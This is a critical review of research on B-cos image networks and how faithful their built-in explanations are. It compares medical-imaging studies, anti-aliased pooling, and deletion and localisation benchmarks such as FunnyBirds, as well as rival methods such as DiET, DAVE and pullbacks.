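Faithfulness correlation measures how well the attributions of randomly chosen pixels predict the change in the output when those pixels are replaced. Rio-Torto and colleagues write that B-cos explanations beat other methods on this metric for all the data except chest X-rays, but in their table these built-in explanations lead only on cervical cells, by 0.144 to 0.143. As with other deletion tests, a low score doesn't mean that the decomposition is inexact.

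Maximum sensitivity measures how much a map changes when slight noise is added to the image. B-cos maps changed much more than the best post-hoc maps, 13 times as much on chest X-rays. A second robustness measure, which accounts for how much the network's internal signals change, favoured B-cos on all four datasets. A doctor who saw two quite different maps for nearly identical X-rays might still lose confidence in the maps.

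B-cos maps were usually sparser, concentrating on fewer pixels. Entropy, the other complexity measure, rises as attribution spreads out. The table marks higher entropy as better, although a concise map has low entropy, so the authors may have understated how well B-cos did here.

They conclude that B-cos explanations are more localised but not clearly better overall in medicine. The table supports that caution. It covers at most 100 images per dataset, or 40 for cervical cells, and includes only images that every model classified correctly. The study therefore provides no evidence about explanations for wrong diagnoses, where a doctor would most need help.

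### Grid patterns in chest X-ray maps

In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Anti-Aliased B-cos Networks*, Kleinmann, Agnihotri and Keuper (2025) addressed a grid pattern that often appeared in their B-cos maps of chest X-rays but had nothing to do with the patient. All three work at the University of Mannheim, and Keuper is also at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. The latest version has a new title and revised methods. Its first author is now Shreyash Arya, who led the B-cosification paper, and Schiele is a co-author. Of the three projects, this one has the closest ties to the original group.

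The grid comes from downsampling. Networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers, often by computing a filter's output only at every second position. Detail too fine for the wider spacing then turns into false patterns, an effect called aliasing. For example, taking every second value from a row of alternating 1s and 0s gives all 1s if the sampling starts at the first pixel and all 0s if it starts at the second. Averaging each pair of neighbours first gives 0.5 everywhere, whatever the starting point.

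W(x) includes every downsampling step, so the distortion from downsampling carries through to the explanation. The grid in the explanation map therefore accurately reflects a flaw in the network's calculation, and smoothing the finished map would only hide that flaw. The researchers instead changed the network so that it computes each filter at every position, applies MaxOut and removes the finest detail before keeping every second value.

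BlurPool removes that detail by averaging nearby values. The first version of the paper also used FLCPooling, which converts the signals into frequencies and deletes those that are too high for the coarser grid. The latest version replaces FLCPooling with ASAP, a related method that also aims to avoid the ripples a sharp cut in frequencies can leave. All three methods are linear and have no bias terms, so the explanation stays exact. They add computation, because a filter that used to skip every second row and column now produces four times as many outputs before pooling.

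Patients often have several conditions at once, so the chest X-ray network makes a separate yes-or-no judgement on each disease instead of picking one class per image. It produces a map for each judgement. A radiologist could compare the evidence for an enlarged heart with the evidence for fluid around the lungs on the same X-ray, and could also look at the map for a disease the network had ruled out.

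### Diagnoses and marked regions

Kleinmann and colleagues used two datasets in which experts had drawn boxes around the diseased areas. One has 26,684 X-rays with or without pneumonia. The other, from VinBigData, has 15,000 X-rays that 17 radiologists annotated for 14 abnormalities.

In the first version, B-cos networks without the new pooling diagnosed almost as well as ordinary ones. For pneumonia, the best ResNet-50 accuracies were 83.9% for B-cos and 84.2% for the ordinary network. On the 14 abnormalities, their F1 scores were 43.7 and 43.9 respectively. The authors say their models outperform CheXNet, an older chest X-ray network with an F1 of 43.5, but that score was for pneumonia alone on a different dataset. The developers of DiET, a rival explanation method, report that they could not train a B-cos network on chest X-rays.

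The latest version includes a less favourable result, from DenseNet-121 on the 14 abnormalities. F1 fell from 46.9 for the ordinary network to 33.7 for plain B-cos and 33.1 for B-cos with ASAP. The ordinary network found 39.8% of the abnormalities and plain B-cos found 27.4%. Yet B-cos had a higher AUROC, 92.6% against 85.0%. AUROC is the chance that a network scores a diseased case above a healthy one. B-cos may therefore rank patients well but need a lower threshold for reporting disease.

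The latest version gives explanation scores averaged over 15 training runs. Each cell in the table has two percentages, and higher is better for both. The first is the share of positive attribution inside the boxes. The second is the overlap, which is the area the map and the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

| Images and network | GradCAM, ordinary network | Plain B-cos | B-cos with BlurPool | B-cos with ASAP |
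|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, ResNet-50 | 16.3 / 4.4 | 24.1 / 4.7 | 20.1 / 10.6 | 21.1 / 9.6 |
| Pneumonia, ConvNeXt-Base | 15.3 / 18.7 | 18.6 / 1.4 | 20.1 / 2.1 | 21.9 / 2.0 |
| 14 abnormalities, ResNet-50 | 9.4 / 9.2 | 9.4 / 2.3 | 9.0 / 5.4 | 9.9 / 5.2 |
| 14 abnormalities, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 14.9 / 17.3 | 12.3 / 2.3 | 14.6 / 4.6 | 11.4 / 2.3 |
| 14 abnormalities, ConvNeXt-Base | 14.1 / 15.6 | 13.2 / 1.6 | 16.2 / 4.6 | 13.4 / 2.8 |
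| 14 abnormalities, DenseNet-121 | 5.3 / 9.1 | 6.9 / 1.9 | 7.1 / 4.3 | 7.2 / 3.1 |

BlurPool improved the overlap in all six settings, and ASAP improved it in five. Their effect on the share of attribution inside the boxes is less consistent. In the first version, only 11.2% of a plain B-cos ResNet-50's attribution fell inside the pneumonia boxes. The boxes covered 11.65% of the image, so an evenly spread map would have done as well. FLCPooling raised the share to 28.3%. In the latest version, the plain network reached 24.1%, and both kinds of pooling lowered it. The new pooling makes the maps easier to read, but whether it also moves attribution towards the disease seems to depend on the network and its training.

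GradCAM on an ordinary network overlapped the boxes better than any B-cos explanation in five of the six settings. When both explanations came from the same B-cos network, GradCAM overlapped the boxes better than the built-in explanation in every setting. The first version of the paper had used example images to argue that B-cos maps outline the relevant regions more precisely than GradCAM.

The shape of the maps probably explains part of this. GradCAM produces broad patches that can fill a box, whereas B-cos maps pick out fine structures and leave gaps between them. The boxes also contain healthy tissue, so a map that fills them isn't necessarily better. The best B-cos version had a larger share of its attribution inside the boxes than GradCAM in five of the six settings, but often by only a point or two.

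Results also vary with how much of the map a user looks at. In the first version, more than half of the attribution fell inside the boxes when the researchers kept only the strongest parts of the maps. Faint attribution spread well beyond the boxes, which the researchers say may be useful context or a weakness. They didn't ask radiologists which they preferred.

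## Benchmark comparisons and challenges to the claims

Researchers who build on B-cos networks often describe the explanations as faithful by design. In *FaCT* (2025), for example, Rao, Schiele and their co-authors make this claim about how B-cos layers tie concepts to the input, and write that post-hoc attributions may not be faithful to the model. The claim holds algebraically in one sense, because the contributions add up to the output. Other researchers usually test faithfulness in a different sense, by removing part of the input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation would suggest.

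### Why an exact sum does not settle faithfulness

The unit from the earlier example, with ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2, outputs 5 for the input (3, 4). The first input value contributes 1.8 of that, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 2.44, to 2.56, because the cosine also falls from 1 to 0.8. With B = 1, the drop would equal the contribution.

Contributions and the effects of deletion can also rank the input values differently. For the input (3, 2), the same unit outputs 3.21, with contributions of 1.70 and 1.51. But deleting the first value lowers the output by 1.93, less than the 2.13 drop from deleting the second.

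An input can affect a unit's output even when its contribution is zero. Given the inputs (3, 4), a unit with ŵ = (1, 0) outputs 1.8, all of it contributed by the first input. The second input has zero weight, but it lowers the cosine, and without it the output would be 3. The B-cos explanation leaves out this suppression, so a user who wants to know how removing part of an image would change the output also needs a deletion test.

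### Removing parts of synthetic birds

Deleting pixels from a photograph creates an image unlike those the network was trained on, so its output may change for that reason alone. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoided this problem with 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, and the researchers can remove any part cleanly. They also included birds with missing parts in the training data. The researchers worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt and did not co-write the B-cos papers, though they thank Böhle, Schiele and Rao for feedback.

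They scored 24 combinations of network and explanation method on three qualities, each from 0 to 1. Completeness is high if the parts marked as important are enough to keep the prediction, if removing them changes it, and if the explanation doesn't mark irrelevant parts. Correctness measures how closely the explanation's ranking of the parts matches their ranking by how much the logit drops when each is removed. Contrastivity measures whether explanations for two different classes highlight the parts typical of each. The table shows a selection.

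| Explanation and network | Mean | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, built-in | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| GradCAM, VGG-16 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, built-in | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients, ViT | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet-50 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| GradCAM, ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

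B-cos came joint sixth of the 24. Hesse and colleagues say that it beats competing methods on the same type of network, in line with the original paper. It does have the highest mean of those methods, but it leads Integrated Gradients by only 0.01, and means for other methods shifted by 0.003 to 0.039 when the researchers retrained the networks. Its lead in correctness is more convincing. B-cos scored 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 means no relation between the two rankings. That corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.18 for Integrated Gradients. B-cos did worse than Integrated Gradients on contrastivity, although the grid pointing game is meant to reward class-specific explanations.

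As part of the test, the researchers removed background objects one at a time. For the B-cos network, 87% of these objects could be removed without lowering the logit by 5% or more, compared with at least 99% for every other network. The researchers call this a slight decrease, but it means that about one background object in eight affected the B-cos network's decision. A faithful explanation of that decision should therefore highlight some of the background, even if the result looks odd.

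### Deleting patches from photographs

The same three researchers extended the idea to real photographs in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024). They divide each ImageNet image into 16 patches, blank out one patch at a time and record how far the logit falls. Their in-domain single-deletion score, which runs from −1 to 1, is the rank correlation between these drops and the attribution in each patch, averaged over the images. The deletions are "in-domain" because the researchers first fine-tune each network on images, half of which have one random patch blanked out.

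The evaluation covered 23 attribution methods, two of which work only on transformers. Among the other 21, B-cos came second with a score of 0.314, far behind BagNet's 0.797. The best post-hoc method on an ordinary ResNet-50, a version of Integrated Gradients, scored 0.255, and GradCAM scored 0.236.

BagNet classifies small squares of 33 × 33 pixels separately and adds up the results. Deleting a patch therefore removes little more than that patch's own share of the evidence, which is close to the assumption behind the test. This simpler design reduces accuracy. After fine-tuning, BagNet reached 68.4% on ImageNet, compared with 75.8% for B-cos and 76.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

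If W(x) stayed fixed when a patch was removed, the B-cos contributions would predict every drop and the score would be 1. The gap between 0.314 and 1 reflects how much W(x) changes, plus whatever the blank patch contributes. The best defense of B-cos is that parts of an image interact in any network that looks at whole objects, and no single score per patch can fully describe those interactions. Hesse and colleagues accept that their test treats patches as independent and say that any simple explanation has to approximate. They did not delete several patches together, so it remains untested whether B-cos explanations better predict the effect of larger deletions.

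These results are for photographs. Groß and colleagues list in-distribution faithfulness tests as future work for their B-cos graph networks.

### What takes the place of a deleted pixel

Deleting part of an image means replacing it with something else, such as black, grey, noise or a blur. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) compared more than 15 attribution methods on an ordinary ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images and a range of replacements. The methods' ranking depended heavily on the replacement, so a researcher could favour a method by choosing a replacement that suits it.

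They prove that this happens even in a linear model. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (3, 2), replacing each input value in turn with zero changes the output by 1.8 and 1.6, so the first value looks more important. Adding 0.5 to each value in turn changes the output by 0.3 and 0.4, so the second looks more important. Methods that multiply weight by input, as a B-cos explanation does, are best when values are replaced with zero, while methods that use only the weights are best when noise is added.

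Picard and colleagues did not include B-cos networks in these comparisons, but the problem also applies to them. B-cos networks encode colour in six input channels, and every colour has at least one nonzero value. Even black becomes three zeros and three ones. Any colour that replaces deleted pixels is therefore a new input that can make its own contributions. The mixed deletion results in the Porto medical study may depend partly on the choice of replacement.

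The in-domain score seems less sensitive to the choice of replacement. When Hesse and colleagues used random values or a blur instead of zeros in both fine-tuning and testing, the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.99 and 0.96. They tried only three replacements, but the result suggests that much of the instability comes from showing networks unfamiliar images. It also makes B-cos's second place in that test better evidence than a deletion score on a network that has never seen blanked-out patches.

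### Robustness and other qualities

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 image classifiers, including 12 B-cos networks and their ordinary counterparts, on nine qualities. Explainability was not one of them, because it depends on the explanation method as well as the network, so the study shows what else changes when a network uses B-cos layers. The result is unflattering to B-cos and comes partly from the institute where B-cos began, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. Schiele is a co-author, and Hesse had moved to the institute.

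| Quality | Ordinary networks | B-cos networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy kept on corrupted images | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy kept on images in other styles, such as sketches | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy kept under deliberate attack | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0033 | 0.0115 |
| Balance between classes | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Focus on the object, not the background | 0.93 | 0.90 |
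| Reliance on shape over texture | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Calibration error measures how far a network's stated confidence differs from its actual chance of being right. The authors write that every quality except shape bias and size dropped significantly. However, the drops in accuracy and class balance meet only their loosest threshold, a p-value below 0.2, while the others meet the usual 0.05.

The largest practical difference is on corrupted images, such as heavily compressed photographs or ones with altered contrast. B-cos networks kept about a quarter of their accuracy on these, while ordinary networks kept more than half. B-cos networks also focused less on the object, which fits their greater sensitivity to the background in *FunnyBirds*. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the pressure to align weights with inputs limits what the network can express, but they did not test this. Differences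 in training may also contribute, since the original B-cos paper recommends a different loss from the usual one.

### Erasing the irrelevant pixels

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), three Harvard researchers with no link to the original group, take a different view of what an explanation should show. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, they say a good attribution picks out an image's signal, the smallest region that carries all the information about the label. They call the rest of the image the distractor, and argue that attributions can reliably pick out the signal only if erasing the distractor leaves the model's output unchanged.

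Their method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), changes a trained network until it has this property. It searches for the smallest mask that preserves the prediction when a uniform colour covers the rest of the image. It then adjusts the network to give nearly the same output whether or not the rest is covered, while staying close to the original network's predictions. The two steps alternate as the masks shrink.

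They compared DiET with B-cos on Hard MNIST, which places a handwritten digit on a coloured background among smaller digits and patches of noise. The score measures the overlap between the true digit's pixels and an equal number of the highest-ranked pixels. B-cos scored 0.465 and DiET 0.461, which is a tie given how much the scores vary between images. The best of the other methods, FullGrad, scored 0.389. They did nothing special to make the B-cos network ignore distractors, so this is a good result from an independent group.

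In a second test, the researchers covered the pixels that each explanation ranked lowest and checked whether the network still classified the images correctly. DiET did much better than B-cos. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that B-cos networks are not robust to changes in the distractor.

The comparison favoured DiET because Bhalla and colleagues had tuned its network on images with uniform colours drawn from around the dataset's average colour, and the test used that average colour. They acknowledge that a poor score can come from the network's reaction to unfamiliar images as well as from a wrong attribution. A defender of B-cos could reply that the contributions still add up to the output on the original image, however the network responds after the erasure. A fairer comparison would first train a B-cos network on images with erased backgrounds, but they did not try this.

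Such training might not remove the whole difference. In the patch-deletion benchmark, the researchers also measured accuracy with the most damaging patch blanked out. Fine-tuning raised this accuracy from 41.9% to 54.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but only from 34.1% to 38.3% for the B-cos version. Together with the results for corrupted images, this suggests that B-cos networks are more sensitive to altered images than ordinary networks are. This sensitivity is a weakness in the model, but it doesn't make the explanation of an unaltered image less exact.

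Bhalla and her colleagues could not train a B-cos network to convergence on their chest X-rays, so they had no B-cos explanations to evaluate on that dataset. They had added a faint patch of noise to every healthy X-ray, and ordinary networks learned to rely on it completely. The groups in Porto and Mannheim did train B-cos networks on chest X-rays, so the problem probably lies in Bhalla's data or training set-up.

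### Averaging over altered copies of an image

Wróbel and colleagues report that their method, DAVE, locates objects better on B-cos ViTs than the networks' own explanations do. DAVE starts from the same matrix, W(x), but computes it for 50 copies of the image altered with small rotations and shifts, occasional mirroring and added noise. It then realigns each result with the original image, averages them all and multiplies the average by the original image. The averaging tends to cancel out patterns that depend on where the patch boundaries fall.

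The researchers tested localisation with the grid pointing game on two-by-two mosaics and by measuring the share of positive attribution inside a box drawn around the object in a single photograph. The table also includes results for an ordinary ViT with DAVE and with Chefer-LRP, a post-hoc method for transformers. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Explanation | Grid pointing game | Inside the object's box |
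|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos ViT | Built-in | 79.67 | 69.41 |
| B-cos ViT | DAVE | 84.00 | 78.55 |
| B-cos ViT with convolutional stem | Built-in | 87.66 | 75.61 |
| B-cos ViT with convolutional stem | DAVE | 88.43 | 79.63 |
| Ordinary ViT | DAVE | 60.19 | 78.60 |
| Ordinary ViT | Chefer-LRP | 54.98 | 80.82 |

DAVE helps most on the B-cos ViT without the stem, whose own maps are noisier than those of the version with it. With the stem, DAVE raises the grid pointing game score by less than one point.

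DAVE's averaged explanation no longer adds up to the output. For the unit with ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2, the effective weight on the first input is 0.6 when the input is (3, 4). Averaging the weights from the two neighbours (3, 3) and (3, 5) gives about 0.61, which makes the total 1.83 instead of 1.8. This difference is small, but it can grow with more layers and larger changes to the image. DAVE also needs 50 passes through the network, while the built-in explanation needs one.

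A defender of B-cos could reply that DAVE explains what is stable across similar images, while the built-in map explains one prediction. If patch boundaries affect that prediction, a developer looking for faults would want to see them. This defence is weaker for ViTs than for convolutional networks. Bernold and colleagues point out in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) that Böhle relaxed the strict rule against bias terms in his ViTs, which therefore lost some of the theoretical guarantees. It is unclear whether DAVE is also more faithful on B-cos networks, because the deletion results in the main text of the DAVE paper cover only ordinary transformers.

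The comparison with the ordinary ViT matters more for the original localisation claim. In the grid pointing game, the built-in B-cos explanations beat every method the researchers tried on ordinary transformers, the best of which scored 65.76. With boxes around single objects, both DAVE and Chefer-LRP on an ordinary ViT beat the built-in explanations. Chefer-LRP produces coarse maps that can easily fill a box, much as GradCAM did on chest X-rays. Still, the B-cos advantage in localisation doesn't carry over to every test, and it is clearest when the network has to separate objects of different classes.

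### Are ordinary networks already aligned?

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) question whether special layers are necessary. They argue that standard pretrained networks already have a meaningful alignment between weights and inputs, but that the usual way of reading it out hides this alignment. None of the three researchers comes from the original B-cos group.

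They again start from W(x), which ordinary networks also have once the bias terms are set aside. The row of W(x) for a class, which they call its "pullback", is the same as the gradient in a ReLU network and tends to look like noise. They blame the noise on the ReLU's all-or-nothing behaviour, which drops a unit slightly below zero from the explanation but counts one slightly above zero in full. They therefore soften this switch, but only on the backward pass that computes the explanation. A unit just below zero might then pass back 40% of the signal instead of none. This leaves the network's predictions unchanged and requires no retraining.

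A second version, PullbackAscent, changes the image slightly in the direction of the softened pullback, computes a new pullback and repeats, usually for five steps. The explanation is the total change to the image. With ten steps towards the class "ostrich", necks, eyes and beaks appear in photographs that contain no ostrich, while ordinary gradients mostly produce noise.

The researchers tested four explanation procedures on a ResNet-50, a VGG and a transformer, once with gradients and once with pullbacks. They made 60 comparisons, using 1,000 ImageNet images and five measures of faithfulness, stability and localisation. Pullbacks were better in 46, worse in seven and inconclusive in seven. On the ResNet-50, the single-step version raised the score in Focus, a mosaic test similar to the grid pointing game, from 0.634 to 0.746. The gains were less consistent on the transformer, where pullbacks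 were better in 13 of 20 comparisons and worse in five.

PullbackAscent did less well on a check of whether explanations for different classes differ. On the ResNet-50, it scored 0.212, against 0.002 for the gradient version (lower is better). Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest this is because classes share visual features. That is plausible, but a user who wants to know why a network chose one class over another needs maps that differ.

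These results show that ordinary networks contain more readable structure than their gradients suggest. They are weaker evidence for alignment in the B-cos sense, because the tests measure the quality of explanations, not the angle between W(x) and the input. The authors concede that the exact pullback, though "algebraically faithful", can be noisy. In the ReLU networks, it becomes readable only after softening, after which it no longer adds up to the output. B-cos networks were designed to produce a readable map that also adds up exactly to the output.

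In Böhle's experiments on CIFAR-10, explanations grew sharper as B rose, so alignment pressure does add something to what a network would learn without it. But those experiments used only exact maps, and softened pullbacks on the B = 1 network might have closed part of the gap. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* includes no B-cos network in its main experiments, so it does not show which approach gives better explanations on the same images.
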